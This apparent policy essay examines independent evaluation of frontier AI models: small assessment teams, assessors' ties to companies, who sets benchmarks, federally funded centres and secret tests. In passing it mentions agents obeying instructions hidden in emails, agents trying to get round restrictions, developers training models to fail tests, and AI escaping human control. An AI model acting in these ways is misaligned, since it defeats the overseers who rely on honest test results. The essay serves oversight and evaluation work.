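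The assessment teams are small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks, or about six months' work by one person. METR's team held about fifteen interviews. If all six of Apollo's people work full time at OpenAI, they will do the equivalent of two years' work by one person, most of it on a single kind of risk.

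Even skilled people with good access can end up very unsure. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of improvement were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 times the old rate. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. More staff could have run more checks, but might not have narrowed the range much.

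Governments need the same specialists, but Saif Khan complained in June that American officials had hired none. Companies are spending far more on assessment than a small nonprofit can. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. The money could train many new assessors, but it could also draw experienced ones away from government.

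Some auditors must meet competence rules. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires a notified body to have enough staff with knowledge of the relevant types of AI system at all times, but it does not specify how many are enough or how to test them. The international standard ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. An auditor qualified to inspect a company's procedures could still have little experience in eliciting a frontier model's full capabilities.

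A regulator could test that second skill directly by planting a fault in a copy of a system, such as letting an agent obey instructions hidden in emails, and seeing whether the assessor finds it within a week. Regularly finding such faults would be better evidence of competence than a certificate. The regulator would need new faults for each round of testing, because assessors would soon learn to look for the old ones.

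### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

If expert judgement is scarce, AI models might provide some of it. One way to test this would be to show several models pairs of AI safety proposals and count how often each model prefers the proposal that experts chose.

Tossing a coin for each pair would give 50 matches on average, and between 40 and 60 about 19 times out of 20. The model's score falls within that range, so it could be due to guessing, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. An assessor would need to see the model do well on many more pairs before relying on its judgement.

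A regulator could give the same test to people. If qualified experts disagreed with one another on a quarter of the pairs, a decision based on one assessor's judgment would depend partly on which assessor was chosen.

Models are more useful for work that a person can check. An assessor can't read a million transcripts, but a model can pick out those in which an agent tried to get round a restriction, and the assessor can then read those and a random sample of the rest. METR spent most of its free tokens from Anthropic on data analysis. If an assessor uses a company's own model to look for faults in that company's models, the model might miss the same things that its developer missed. The random sample helps with that too, as long as people read it.

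### Assessors' ties to the companies

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. But an assessor can depend on a company in other ways. METR uses access and tokens from several AI companies for its evaluations, research and engineering, and could do much less without them.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people, and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR.

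METR's record is evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. When METR criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May, it published both its original review and the version it updated after Anthropic responded, with an appendix on the differences.

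The objection about authority is stronger. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the practice of placing resident examiners in large banks, but those examiners work for regulators with legal powers and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. METR has published disagreements that somewhat embarrassed Anthropic, but nobody knows what would happen if it reached a conclusion that would stop a product launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on decisions.

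Other assessors have commercial ties. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when they trust AI products. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work at OpenAI looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who work in its offices. It may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is fair, but a company could abuse this power to keep out its toughest critics.

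OpenAI's protocols provide for conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. A law could do more by guaranteeing assessors a fixed term of access that a company can't cut short and funding them through a levy on all frontier developers. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### Who chooses what to measure

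An assessor with no ties to a company may still rely on evaluations that the company helped design. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that make and sell AI also play a leading part in designing and promoting the evaluations that governments use to oversee it. The same test score can then serve as advertising, a safety measure, and evidence for or against new regulation.

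Abdu and Jacobs say this works because people talk about evaluations as if they were standards. Experts in a subject develop a standard by agreement, and a recognised body usually approves it. A company can publish a benchmark without that agreement, yet policymakers may give it similar authority. Abdu and Jacobs worry that decisions about matters such as privacy and civil rights then pass from specialists in those fields to AI engineers. They also point to the headlines when GPT-4 passed the bar exam, though a lawyer's job is very different from taking an exam.

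METR's work at Anthropic shows how the choice of measure can affect a result. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of an index of AI capabilities, was that Anthropic's models have improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An assessor who used only Anthropic's version would not have seen the difference between the two figures.

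OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow. Such a list is useful because companies know their systems best, but an assessor who never goes beyond it will find only the kinds of problem that OpenAI expected.

The contrast Abdu and Jacobs draw with formal standards is weaker in practice, because large companies also send experts to Europe's standards committees. These committees take years to agree, and outsiders can't check every member's employer. A quicker remedy is to reserve perhaps a third of every assessment's time for questions the assessor chooses without the company's approval.

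### Federally funded centres as a second check

Governments can also have conflicts of interest. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models exceed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch mistakes. In a secret process, a fault like the one that made an AISI hacking test unsolvable might go unnoticed for months.

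The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are research organisations that work under long-term government contracts. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

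The centres would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors the centres. A centre that criticised the NSA would be criticising part of its own sponsor. Congress could reduce this problem by having the centres send their findings to its intelligence committees as well.

The federation accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers the cost manageable. The added time could be a serious problem, because a review lasts at most 30 days. If a centre took ten days to check each result, the NSA would have only twenty left for its own tests, or the developer would have to wait. The centre could save most of that time by checking the benchmark before any model arrives, and again whenever the NSA changes it. The NSA might need to change it several times a year at the current pace of progress, but those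 checks would not delay any release.

### Secret tests and public scrutiny

Secret questions prevent a developer from training a model on the answers, even by accident. They also make it harder for a developer that wants to avoid regulation to train a model to fail. The NSA's classified benchmark guards against both. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST similarly has a platform that grades models on exclusive data.

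Outsiders can't find faults in a test they have never seen. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on judgements they can't inspect. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If assessors publish only their verdicts, other researchers can't learn from their mistakes or build a better test.

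Testers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping only the questions and answers secret. They can still publish which abilities a test covers, how many tasks it has, how much computing time each attempt gets and how often the scoring is wrong, without giving a developer much to train on. Redactions to protect trade secrets need a different solution, because they are meant to keep information from competitors. A company that insists on them could let a second assessor, whom it did not choose, read the full report and publish an opinion on whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

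Testers can also publish old tasks once they have replaced them. Models outgrow hacking tests so quickly that within a year there may be little reason to keep a task secret, and researchers could then look for faults the original testers missed. Tasks about biological weapons may have to stay secret for much longer, since the answers could help someone build one. A second team with security clearance is probably the only outside check available for those tasks.
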